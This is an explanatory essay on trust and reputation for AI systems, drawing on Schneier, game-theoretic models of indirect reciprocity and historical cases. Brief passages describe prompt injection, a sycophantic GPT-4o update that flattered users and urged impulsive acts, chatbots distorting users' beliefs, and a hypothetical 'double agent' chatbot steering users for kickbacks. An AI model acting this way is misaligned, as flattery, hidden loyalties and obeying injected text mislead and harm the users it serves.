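# Trust and reputation for AI systems that serve strangers

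## What do trust and reputation mean when one party is an AI?

Trusting a party means relying on it without being able to control what it does, and reputation is one of the oldest ways to decide whom to rely on. People hear how a shopkeeper or lender has treated others and pass it on, and shopkeepers and lenders behave better because they know this happens. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a new kind of party to these dealings. A single chatbot may answer millions of people who never meet one another. AI agents, which can take actions such as buying or booking as well as answer questions, have begun to deal with shops, banks and airlines on people's behalf.

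Booking a flight is a simple example. In Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents to Find Cheaper Flights*, a reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún, with fixed dates and baggage rules. The agent clicked through dozens of screens for 21 minutes, found a $767 JetBlue fare, filled in the passenger form and stopped for permission before paying. Google's ordinary AI search then found a fare $138 lower in under ten seconds. Other agents have completed the purchase. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter logged in to Southwest's website, then let the assistant in her Comet browser select the fare class and enter her details. Once she confirmed, it paid with the card stored in her frequent-flyer account.

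Neither the traveller nor the airline can judge such an agent as they would an acquaintance. The traveller has not watched it spend other people's money, and she can learn little from its patient manner in the chat about whether it compared all the fares. The airline sees clicks from a customer's account. Such agents do make mistakes. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy.

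On November 11, 2026, United Airlines closed its website and app to unapproved AI agents. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, an agent now needs prior written permission, even if the traveller willingly shared the password and supervises the booking, and United says it will cancel without notice any ticket that an unapproved agent books or changes. United warned of exposed credentials, unintended purchases and lost miles in a statement quoted in Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Airlines also have financial concerns. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "another middleman", and JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry in part that AI intermediaries will eventually ask for payment.

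United's rule applies equally to careful and careless agents until the airline approves one, and it has not announced approval for any outside personal booking agent. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* notes that JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from acting in its customers' accounts a month earlier. Delta and American, by contrast, have made some allowance for AI-assisted transactions.

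### The parties behind "the AI"

The word "AI" in a case like this covers several parties. The model is the trained program that produces the text and chooses the next step. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the company that offers a product or agent built on it. Google is both when a traveller uses the Gemini agent, but a small travel firm can also build an agent on another company's model. The agent is the system that does the booking. The traveller is its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and the airline is the counterparty, the party the agent deals with.

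The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking that shows how these parties can work together. Booked AI, the operator, ran an agent that found a flight through the booking company Travelport. The customer approved the flight and price. Mastercard tied that approval to the payment, so a charge that didn't match it would not have gone through, and the agent never saw the card number. The airline remained the merchant and issued the ticket through its own systems, so it could take the money without judging whether the agent was honest. This was one transaction, reported by companies with an interest in selling the method. The check could stop a wrong charge, but it could not show the traveller whether the agent had left out a better flight.

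### Trust, reputation and moral pressure

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2012), in *Liars and Outliers*, cites two definitions of trust that both fit the traveller. The political scientist Russell Hardin defines trust as giving someone else discretion to affect one's interests, and the sociologist Piotr Sztompka defines it as a bet on what others will do. Schneier also separates trust in a person's intentions from trust in their actions. We trust a friend's intentions because we know the friend, so we expect them to do the right thing whatever comes up. With a stranger, we may trust only her actions. We expect her to stop at a red light, without knowing or caring what she would like to do, because the consequences of running it would be too serious for her.

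In later work he calls these interpersonal trust and social trust. Interpersonal trust is reliance on a particular person because of their character and one's relationship with them. Social trust is reliance on strangers or services because rules and systems make their conduct predictable. His book opens with him letting a plumber into his house without checking who the man was. He explains that his trust was less in the plumber than in the insurance company that recommended him, the training and bonding of plumbers, and the courts that would act if the man robbed him.

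Reputation is what others believe about a party's likely conduct, based on reports of its past conduct. It helps people choose whom to deal with, and it gives the party a reason to behave well, since a bad reputation can lose it future dealings. *Reputational Pressures*, the chapter on the subject in Schneier's book, argues that people are poor at telling a liar from an honest person in advance, but good at noticing a cheat afterwards and punishing the cheat through reputation. Game theorists have worked out when such punishment is enough to keep people honest. A traveller whose AI agent books a flight to the wrong Naples also finds out afterwards, but it is much less clear who else will hear of the mistake and whom the bad report will hurt.

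Moral pressure is the pull of conscience and of other people's approval or disapproval. Schneier defines it more narrowly, counting only what comes from inside a person's own head and placing other people's reactions under reputation. The wider definition is useful because disapproval can influence someone without anyone else hearing about it. A travel agent who blushes when a client complains feels moral pressure even if the client never tells anyone else. If the client warns her friends, the agent's reputation is also at stake.

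### Four pressures, and which of them scale

Schneier's model has four "societal pressures" that induce people to cooperate when they would gain by cheating: morals, reputation, institutions and security systems. Institutional pressure comes from rules and laws, with penalties that a group usually delegates someone to enforce. Security systems include locks, fences, alarms, audits that find the culprit afterwards, and arrangements that help a victim recover. He argues that security, unlike the other pressures, can physically constrain people no matter how untrustworthy they are.

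Four pressures help keep a human travel agent honest. She would feel bad about cheating a client, and she would lose business if word got around. Contract law gives the client a claim against her, and the card company can block a strange charge. Card controls work on an AI agent in much the same way, and contract law can apply to the company that runs it. It is far less obvious whether anything in the software responds to conscience or to a bad reputation.

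Schneier argues in *AI and Trust* (2025), an essay drawn from a conference talk, that laws and security technologies scale better than morals and reputation, and so make trust among strangers possible. You can trust a friend to carry a parcel across town because you know how reliable the friend is, but a delivery service can grow worldwide only if law and technology hold it to its task. He gave some of the reasons in *Technological Advances*, a chapter of his 2012 book. A larger society contains more cheats even if their share of the population stays the same, so they can organise more easily, and cheating can come to look normal when enough of it is visible. People also deal with one another more often, over longer distances and about more things.

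Schneier's chapter describes laws and security systems as additions to morals and reputation, and warns that growth makes the whole apparatus more expensive and less flexible. *Our New Regimes of Trust* (Schneier, 2013) adds that laws do not work in isolation and that much of our security still comes from morals and reputation. The 2025 essay divides the roles more sharply, with morals and reputation working from person to person to support interpersonal trust, while laws and technologies support social trust.

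His own best-known example does not fit that division well. He writes that taxi driving used to be one of the most dangerous occupations in the United States, and that Uber changed this because driver and passenger are both under constant surveillance and both compete for star rankings. He gives no figures for the improvement. A star ranking is also a reputation, since strangers report on past conduct and other strangers read the result. Ten years earlier, *The Automation of Reputation* (Schneier, 2015) listed Uber and eBay ratings as reputation systems, along with credit scores. In a small town, he explained, a lender knows the borrower's name and history. Credit reports replaced that personal knowledge with a record, which let people borrow from lenders on the other side of the country.

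So the claim about scale applies only to reputation that travels by acquaintance and gossip. Reputation can reach millions of people once someone builds a system that keeps a lasting record and lets strangers consult it. *Book Review* (2012), which discusses Schneier's model, gives the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange as a second example. As far as the reviewer could tell, the site relied mainly on moral and reputational pressure, through an explicit scoring system, and already had millions of users. Recorded reputations have weaknesses that gossip did not. A thief can break into the credit bureau's database or borrow under someone else's good name, and sellers can buy reviews. It is even harder to say what people could learn about an AI from ratings, but Schneier's framework gives no reason to rule them out from the start.

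### A service with the manner of a friend

Schneier's main worry about AI is that people will apply the wrong kind of trust to it. He argues that we already do this with companies when we feel loyal to a brand as if it were a person. A chatbot makes the mistake easier because it converses. In the 2023 version of *AI and Trust*, he explains that people are people all the way through, so we are used to assuming that whatever talks like a person is one. An AI system talks like a person but is a product that a company built and controls. He adds that the human manner is a design choice, and that the same company could have made its assistant look as impersonal as a search engine.

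The mistake matters because people scrutinize a friend's advice less than a salesman's. Schneier asks whether a chatbot recommended an airline because its fare was the best or because the airline paid the AI company a kickback. He calls a service a double agent if it appears to work for the user but also works for its owner. The columnist John Thornhill describes an older form of the problem in *AI travel agents?*. When he applied for a permit to enter Canada, the top Google result was a sponsored link that offered to handle it for C$99, while the government's own site, much lower down, charged C$7. A search page at least shows the alternatives, which an agent that returns a single recommendation may not do. Booking.com backs the travel agent Lola, whose launch partners include Booking's own brands. That is no evidence that Lola steers anyone, but a traveller could not tell from a pleasant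 conversation with it whether it does.

Besides disloyalty, Schneier's 2023 list of ways misplaced trust can go wrong includes incompetence, as in the Naples booking, and inconsistency, where a user wrongly expects a system to repeat what it did before. The 2025 essay puts more weight on outside tampering, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model cannot tell them from legitimate data. This especially weakens reputation as a basis for trust, because an agent with a clean ten-year record might act against you after reading a web page, which a friend with an equally good record is unlikely to do.

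Schneier concludes that the market will not supply trustworthy AI by itself, so governments must, and that their rules should bind the people and companies behind AI systems. He accuses lawmakers of trying to regulate the AIs instead, citing the European Union's AI Act. That criticism doesn't fit the Act well, because its duties fall largely on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems. He has a stronger underlying reason, which is that some human is always responsible for what an AI does, at least in the near future, and a penalty has to reach someone it can influence. In the 2023 talk he proposed duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who must by law act in their clients' best interests.

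"The people behind the AI" include its user, operator and developer, and a penalty may not affect them all equally. When United cancels a ticket that an unapproved agent booked, the traveller loses the seat, while the operator and the developer lose nothing directly. The traveller chose to use the agent but had no influence over how it was trained or tested. A rule can therefore satisfy Schneier's principle that humans should answer for AI and still penalise the human least able to improve the system.

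### Three settings

Reputation's usefulness also depends on who is dealing with whom. When one AI service answers millions of users, each user wants to know whether it will serve her well. Other users have plenty of experience that could help her judge, but it is scattered across private conversations, and she will never meet the people who had them.

Trust works differently when an agent deals with third parties on a principal's behalf, as in the flight booking. The airline did not choose the agent and gains nothing from its loyalty to the traveller. It wants to know whose agent this is, what the traveller has allowed it to do, and who will pay if something goes wrong. An identity credential may be more useful for this than a good reputation. The traveller still worries about divided loyalty.

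Agents of different owners may also deal directly with one another. Schneier expects that people who want to know a restaurant's opening hours will go back to asking, through their agents, and the restaurant's AI will reply. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025), he imagines exchanges with higher stakes, in which a personal assistant negotiates a bank loan or does a first-round job interview with an AI recruiter. Where a small-town loan officer could have asked around about an applicant, Schneier writes that the bank and the employer will want relevant data and some proof that the data are complete and accurate.

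## Why do reputation and moral pressure work in small communities?

A borrower in a small town has a reason to repay even without a conscience or a court to compel him, because his neighbours talk. Game theorists use a model called the donation game to work out how strong that reason is and how it weakens when news spreads poorly.

### The donation game

In each round of the game, people meet in pairs. One person in each pair, the donor, can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. For example, a donor might spend an hour helping a neighbour cover a roof before a storm, which saves the neighbour three hours of repairs, so c = 1 and b = 3. If the donor refuses, which game theorists call defecting, neither person gains or loses anything.

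*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the game in which no two people are paired for more than one round, and each person alternates between giving and receiving. Nobody can return a favour to the person who did it or directly punish a refusal. Any help has to come from indirect reciprocity, which means helping people who have a record of helping others.

Everyone is better off if everyone helps, since each person then gives up 1 and receives 3 over two rounds. But a donor still keeps 1 by refusing today, so his choice depends on whether he loses anything later by refusing. In the model, the next round has a weight γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the round after that has γ², and so on. A low γ can mean that people are impatient or may soon move away.

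Suppose first that only the donor and the recipient see what happened, which is called private monitoring. The donor's next partner hasn't heard what he did, so she can't treat him differently for it. Refusing therefore saves him c without changing his future. Zhu and colleagues prove that, however patient people are, universal refusal is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which nobody could gain by changing what they do.

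Now suppose that everyone sees everything, and that people help anyone with a clean record and shun anyone who has defected. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after, and so on. From his turn as donor, staying honest is worth

V = −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who defects gives up nothing now but gets no more help, so his total is zero. He does at least as well by being honest if V is at least zero, which means γ ≥ c/b. In the roofing example, the next round has to count for at least a third as much as the present one.

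This works only if the game has no known end. Nobody has a reason to help in a final round, so nobody loses future help by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium even when everyone is patient and sees everything, because people who expect a good reputation to bring them no help have no reason to earn one. Reputation can keep people honest when the condition is met, but a community still has to get into the habit of helping those with good reputations.

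### How much has to become known

Even in a village, some defections go unnoticed. Suppose a defection becomes known with probability q, and everyone then shuns the defector for good. If it stays hidden, he carries on with a clean record.

An honest donor's value V already includes the c he pays this round, so the future he is protecting is worth V + c. A donor who defects once pays nothing now and keeps that future with chance 1 − q. Honesty therefore pays if V ≥ (1 − q)(V + c), which rearranges to

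q ≥ c/(V + c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and a weight of γ = 0.9, V is about 8.9 and the threshold is about 10%. People who expect to go on living together can therefore miss about nine defections in ten, and defecting still won't be worthwhile. At γ = 0.5, V falls to about 0.67 and the threshold rises to 60%. At γ = 1/3, every defection has to be discovered. A community can therefore manage with poor information about members who have a lot to lose, but it needs to watch people closely if they are just passing through.

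These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that news reaches everyone at once, nobody forgives, and no honest person gets a bad reputation by mistake. False reports would lower the value of staying honest and so raise the threshold.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who introduced the best-known models of indirect reciprocity in 1998, arrived at a simpler condition, q > c/b. Here q has a slightly different meaning, the probability of knowing someone's reputation, as *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains. A habitual defector gets b from every partner who doesn't know his reputation, or (1 − q)b on average, while people who help one another net b − c. Helping does better if q exceeds c/b, which is one third in the roofing example.

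Patience doesn't appear in this condition because a defector gets a fresh chance with each new partner who doesn't know his reputation. In the earlier calculation, a single discovery ends his prospects for good, so the more he values the future, the less often discovery has to happen to deter him. The 2021 paper also points out that Nowak and Sigmund's condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, with knowledge of a stranger's reputation in place of kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, animals help relatives if their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

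### Refusing the right people

Both calculations assume that people can shun a defector without hurting their own reputations. That depends on how the community judges people who shun defectors.

The simplest reputation rule is image scoring, under which helping raises a person's score and refusing lowers it, whoever was asking. Suppose Anna won't lend Ben her tools because he never returned Carl's. Her score falls just as it would if she had turned away an honest neighbour. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes how someone who rightly refuses a person with a low score may then go without help herself. Anna would do better to lend Ben the tools, so Ben faces no penalty for keeping Carl's.

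The economist Robert Sugden's standing rule avoids this. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing someone who is also in good standing, so Anna keeps hers when she refuses Ben. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) explains a stricter rule, stern judging, under which people also lose good standing by helping someone in bad standing. Both rules need more information than image scoring, because the neighbours have to know that Anna refused Ben and what Ben had done.

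This information is easy to leave out. Zhu and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which nobody sees other people's dealings, but each recipient tells everyone whether the donor helped. The report doesn't include the recipient's own record. If we take this setup literally, a donor who refuses to help a known defector would be reported as a defector too. He would do better to help, giving up c, and keep his good name, so the threat of shunning isn't credible. Zhu and colleagues recognise that bare labels often fail when people need context, and they let the language-model agents in their experiments gossip in full sentences.

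*Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) reviews theoretical work showing that image scoring is unstable when people sometimes make mistakes, while standing can survive. The review also reports that standing did no better than image scoring in experiments with people, because information and gossip spread imperfectly. Standing also demands more of the people who apply it.

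A community can avoid some of this difficulty by punishing more mildly. Wolitzky's survey of the game theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), discusses games in which people can walk away from a partner. Walking away from an honest partner brings no gain, so others needn't work out whether someone who left was punishing or cheating. For example, a customer who stops using a bad builder doesn't look like a bad customer to other builders.

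### What group size changes

A small community can sustain cooperation without gossip. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this is possible even if each member knows only what has happened to him personally. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. Cheating spreads by contagion until it reaches the person who started it, so someone patient enough to care about those later losses won't cheat in the first place.

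A larger group delays the punishment, but not by much. The number of people affected roughly doubles each round at first, so a breakdown takes about ten rounds to reach a thousand people and about twenty to reach a million. Wolitzky calls the mathematical condition quite permissive, but for any given level of patience there is a group size beyond which people gain by cheating.

People who cheat no matter what do much more damage to the scheme. Wolitzky describes results from his work with Takuo Sugaya in which each member has a small, fixed chance of being such a person. In a large enough anonymous group, average payoffs then fall close to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the members are. The group already has so many cheats that one more makes almost no difference to what anyone else experiences, so an otherwise honest person loses little by joining them. The extra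 cheats that Schneier expects in a larger society would therefore also make each new one harder to notice.

Recognising one's partners isn't enough to sustain cooperation if any two people seldom meet again. Each person sees only one partner's conduct per round, and by the time the group has seen enough to keep track of everyone, punishment comes too late to matter. But if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they deal, the information passed on in each meeting grows with the size of the group, and cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions.

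Kandori's second result is that sufficiently patient members can sustain any outcome that benefits them all if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. As long as someone maintains the labels, a stranger can read them instead of relying on personal experience, which fails in a large group.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers and overseas agents

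The best-known modern field study is Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991). Ellickson, a law professor, asked ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, what they did when cattle strayed and caused damage. The law on who had to pay varied within the county, but the neighbours mostly ignored it. They believed an owner should control his animals and make good the damage, and they kept rough mental accounts of favours owed in both directions. If an owner didn't do his part, neighbours reminded him, then gossiped about him, and might eventually take action against his cattle.

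Shasta County met the model's conditions unusually well. The neighbours expected to deal with one another for years, on many matters besides cattle, and a broken fence was hard to hide. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the ranchers as a practical example of community enforcement. They explain that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups because members can observe one another's behaviour accurately.

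*Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Lisa Bernstein's study of the diamond trade, describes a richer and more organised community. New York dealers passed valuable stones to one another on a handshake. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and if a member didn't pay what he owed, the club displayed his name and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. The club didn't rely on gossip to spread the news, and it decided who was in the wrong first. Many dealers also belonged to the same close religious communities, so cheating could harm a dealer outside his business too.

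The third case is much older, and historians disagree about it. The Maghribi traders were eleventh-century Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports. The economist Avner Greif used letters and other documents from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue, to argue that the traders kept their agents honest by sharing news and jointly refusing to hire any who cheated. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein, 2008) describes this as a claim that an informal network worked without central coordination or state enforcement.

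Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, re-examined the evidence and rejected this account. They found that none of the examples cited as proof of a coalition showed that one existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce their agreements with agents. They accepted that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) with a quantitative analysis of the sources. He maintained that the law had only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and accused his critics of relying on legal actions unrelated to trade.

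The two sides therefore disagree about how far the informal network reached and how much the courts mattered. The ranchers and the diamond dealers are more reliable evidence that reputation can govern valuable dealings. But courts existed in those cases too, and nobody can observe how the same people would have behaved without them.

### Disapproval without a penalty

In all these cases, people with a bad reputation also lose money or help, so it is hard to tell whether disapproval has any effect by itself. David Masclet, Charles Noussair, Steven Tucker and Marie-Claire Villeval tested the two kinds of punishment separately in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003). Small groups chose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefited everyone. In one version, they could give each other points that expressed disapproval but had no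 effect on anyone's earnings. Contributions rose, at first by about as much as in a version where the points took money away, but in later rounds the fines worked better. Moral pressure can evidently change conduct without a material threat, at least among people who care what the others in the room think, but part of its effect wears off.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Wolitzky describes research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty in rural western Kenya, where school committees in more ethnically diverse areas put less verbal pressure on parents who were behind on fees. Those areas also had less school funding and worse-maintained wells. The researchers think this is because people can shame and sanction members of their own group, whose friends and relatives they know, much more easily than outsiders.

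An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, supports part of this. Participants who divided money anonymously were equally generous to their own ethnic group and to others. When the recipient could see who they were, they gave substantially more to members of their own group. The researchers, and Wolitzky after them, attribute this to fear of later punishment. But the division itself carried no penalty, so embarrassment could also explain the result.

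### Judges and records at the medieval fairs

Merchants at a large trade fair couldn't know everyone's history, and no state could reliably pursue a cheat across borders. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* illustrates the problem with characters from Shakespeare. If Antonio sells Bassanio inferior goods and then leaves town, Bassanio can do little about it.

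*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that private judges could make reputation work with far less information than gossip would need. In their model, a merchant pays the judge a small fee before a deal to learn whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the record is clean, the two trade. If one then cheats, the other can complain, and the judge may order damages. The judge cannot force the cheat to pay, but he records any unpaid damages, and later merchants who consult him will not deal honestly with that person. A cheat who wants to keep trading therefore pays, as long as the damages cost him less than the lost business.

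The model also gives merchants a reason to check the record, because only someone who paid for the check can complain afterwards. Without that rule, merchants would save the fee and rely on everybody else's checks, and once nobody checked, a merchant could leave a judgment unpaid without consequence. The abstract lists five things the system has to induce merchants to do, each of which may leave them worse off: behave honestly, punish violators, find out how others behaved, give evidence, and pay judgments against them. In small communities, some of this takes almost no inducement because people enjoy gossiping.

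The account has drawn strong criticism as history. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the public authorities' policies. The model is still useful as a design because it shows how a record of unpaid debts can discipline people who never meet twice, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that such a record can work without a state.

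### Five conditions

Taken together, the models and cases suggest five conditions that reputation needs in order to restrain a party.

1. Others can recognise the same party again. The judge's record is useless against a merchant who comes to the next fair under a different name.

2. Others learn what the party did. This takes effort even when nobody is hiding anything. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, give the example of a buyer who may need a lot of time to tell whether a seller sent a fake. They model trust as a decision to check a partner less often after a run of good behaviour. That saves effort and can support cooperation when the temptation to cheat is high, but it also gives an opening to a partner who behaves well until the checks become rare.

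3. Others believe the reports. In Zhu and colleagues' model a recipient gains nothing by lying, but he gains nothing by telling the truth either. Outside the model, rivals and friends have their own reasons to distort what they say. Villagers can discount a known liar, while a reader of anonymous reviews may have to spend time working out which ones are genuine.

4. People share a standard for judging conduct. This is less automatic than the theory assumes. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave people everyday scenarios in which someone refused to help a person who deserved refusal. Stable cooperation requires them to call this good, according to the theory. The participants called it neither good nor bad and withheld judgment.

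5. The sanction costs the wrongdoer something. In two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, researchers whose work Wolitzky summarises asked residents whom they spent time with and from whom they had borrowed. Their model treats those relationships as a kind of collateral, because a borrower who defaults can lose the friendship of the lender and of the people who vouched for him. The least valuable relationship in a chain of acquaintances limits how much it can secure, and the lending data broadly fitted that prediction. A borrower who wouldn't miss any of those people could default at no social cost.

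## What changes when one AI serves millions of strangers?

The borrowers in Lima had friends in common with their lenders, but most users of a popular chatbot have no such link. Each user talks to it alone, often about something she wouldn't mention to a neighbour, and usually only she and the company running the service have a record of its answers. If other users never hear about its bad advice, they can hardly avoid the chatbot because of it.

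### How often a bad answer comes to light

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations. A user who has 1,000 conversations a year then has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer that year. More than a third of such users would go ten years without one, so a user can learn little about the risk from her own good experience.

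A community of 150 such users could expect to receive 15 harmful answers a year, more than one a month. If its members shared their experiences, they would soon know that the chatbot sometimes gives bad advice, and probably on which subjects.

At the same rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 harmful answers daily. If users recognise 5% of them as harmful and report 1% of those, they notice 500 and report five, so each harmful answer has a 0.05% chance of being reported. In the donation game, about 10% of defections had to become known to keep patient people honest, 200 times the share reported here.

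This chance depends only on the share of bad answers that people recognise and report, so it would be just as low for a service with a hundred users. The villagers would do badly too if they recognised only 5% of their 15 cases, since fewer than one a year would come up in conversation. Their advantage is that they pass on most of what they notice, and they may notice more because they see how their neighbours' problems turn out.

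The comparison with the game also breaks down in other ways. The donor decides each time whether to help, while a company decides how much to spend on finding and fixing faults, so only the fault has to become known, not every bad answer it causes. Five reports a day add up to about 1,800 a year, and someone who collected them in one place would have a good chance of finding the pattern. The 10% threshold also falls as the wrongdoer has more to lose. A 0.05% chance of being discovered would be enough if the future at stake were worth 2,000 times what the company saves on one answer, and for a large company it surely is. But the game assumes that everyone leaves after a single discovery, and users won't leave over reports that only the company has seen.

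Mistaken complaints make the pattern harder to find. If one conversation in a million leads someone to complain about a good answer, about 100 such complaints arrive each day along with the five genuine ones. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size about ten above or below its average. By the common standard of three standard deviations, even an analyst who knew the usual level exactly would need more than five weeks of counts to conclude that the extra five were real.

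Measured rates suggest that one in 10,000 is plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. They calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

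This figure measures risk rather than harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so the 5% recognition rate in the example may be too high for this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues add that people who later regret following the advice may never return to the chatbot to complain.

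The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A programmer's honest recommendation of the chatbot is therefore of very little help to a friend who wants advice about her marriage.

### Advice that users can't judge afterwards

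Users often miss a bad answer because nothing reveals it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a freelancer that she can't deduct her home office. She pays too much tax, the tax office has no reason to object, and she still thinks the chatbot is good with tax. Medical advice has the same problem. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that people without medical training have few independent ways to check a recommendation, which makes them easier to sway and less likely to notice when it is wrong.

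Economists call this kind of advice a credence good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes credence goods from goods that a buyer can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, and goods that she can judge after consuming them, such as wine. The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may not be able to tell even afterwards whether she got it. With car repairs, for example, a mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work he didn't do. The driver will probably notice that he did too little when the car breaks down again, but she may never discover the other two.

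*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a game to show the losses this can cause. A client has either a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. One treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while another costs 2 and solves only the small one. If experts care only about money and nothing constrains them, they always give the cheap treatment, and competition pushes its price down to 3. The client still accepts because she gains 7 half the time and loses 3 the other half, for an average gain of 2. The expert earns 1, so their combined gain averages 3, compared with 6 under honest treatment.

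The evidence is mixed on whether reputation prevents this. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting sellers build a reputation had little influence, while making them liable for solving the client's problem had a crucial effect. But Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes.

Erlei also had language models play the experts. Each game lasted one round, so no reputation could form. Without liability, people were less willing to approach a model than a human expert, and the models earned more than human experts at the clients' expense. The market became much more efficient when human experts could choose the model's objective and clients could see the choice, because experts who told their models to consider the client's interests attracted the clients. A disclosed objective can make up for a missing track record, but only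 if clients have reason to believe it.

People respond to competence when they can see it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which participants relied more on systems they knew were more accurate. It also explains that open conversation could help or hinder users in judging competence, because a long exchange gives them more information about the assistant's competence but also leaves more room for rhetoric and appeals to authority.

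### One name, several systems

A village builder's reputation follows the same person from job to job, but an AI product can change while keeping its name. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had expected a fairly subtle change and had not proactively announced it. It had released five major updates under the name GPT-4o since the previous May, so a user who had come to trust the product over several months might have been relying on the record of earlier versions.

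A product can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March and April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and notified users in the product. It then introduced a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stayed the same throughout. A user could not have detected the changes by checking that she was still using Opus 4.6.

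One name can also cover several models at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a set of models behind a router, a program that chooses which model handles a request. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that the service might switch models for a single message when a conversation turned to a sensitive subject. ChatGPT would disclose the active model if the user asked. Two people who used GPT-5 on the same afternoon could therefore be describing different systems when they discussed it.

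This makes it harder to decide which reports to believe. Claude Code's users described very different symptoms because each change affected different people at different times. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the faults. It says users made the fixes possible by sending in reports or posting specific, reproducible examples online. An AI is easier to check than a villager, because a sceptical reader can ask it the same question again. But the answer may vary between attempts, and the company may have changed the system in the meantime.

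### Disagreement about what a good answer is

A report of a bad answer does little damage to an AI's reputation if readers can't agree that the answer was bad. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, across every culture, and concedes that no single default personality can suit them all. A woman who asks whether to take a job abroad while her parents are ageing may want help putting her own ambitions first, or she may think that an adviser who suggests this doesn't understand what children owe their parents. OpenAI's statement doesn't measure how much users disagree, and some failings, such as inventing a court case, hardly depend on culture.

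Users can also disagree with the experts who test a system. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company followed the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude.ai users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. Users may misjudge what is good for them, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

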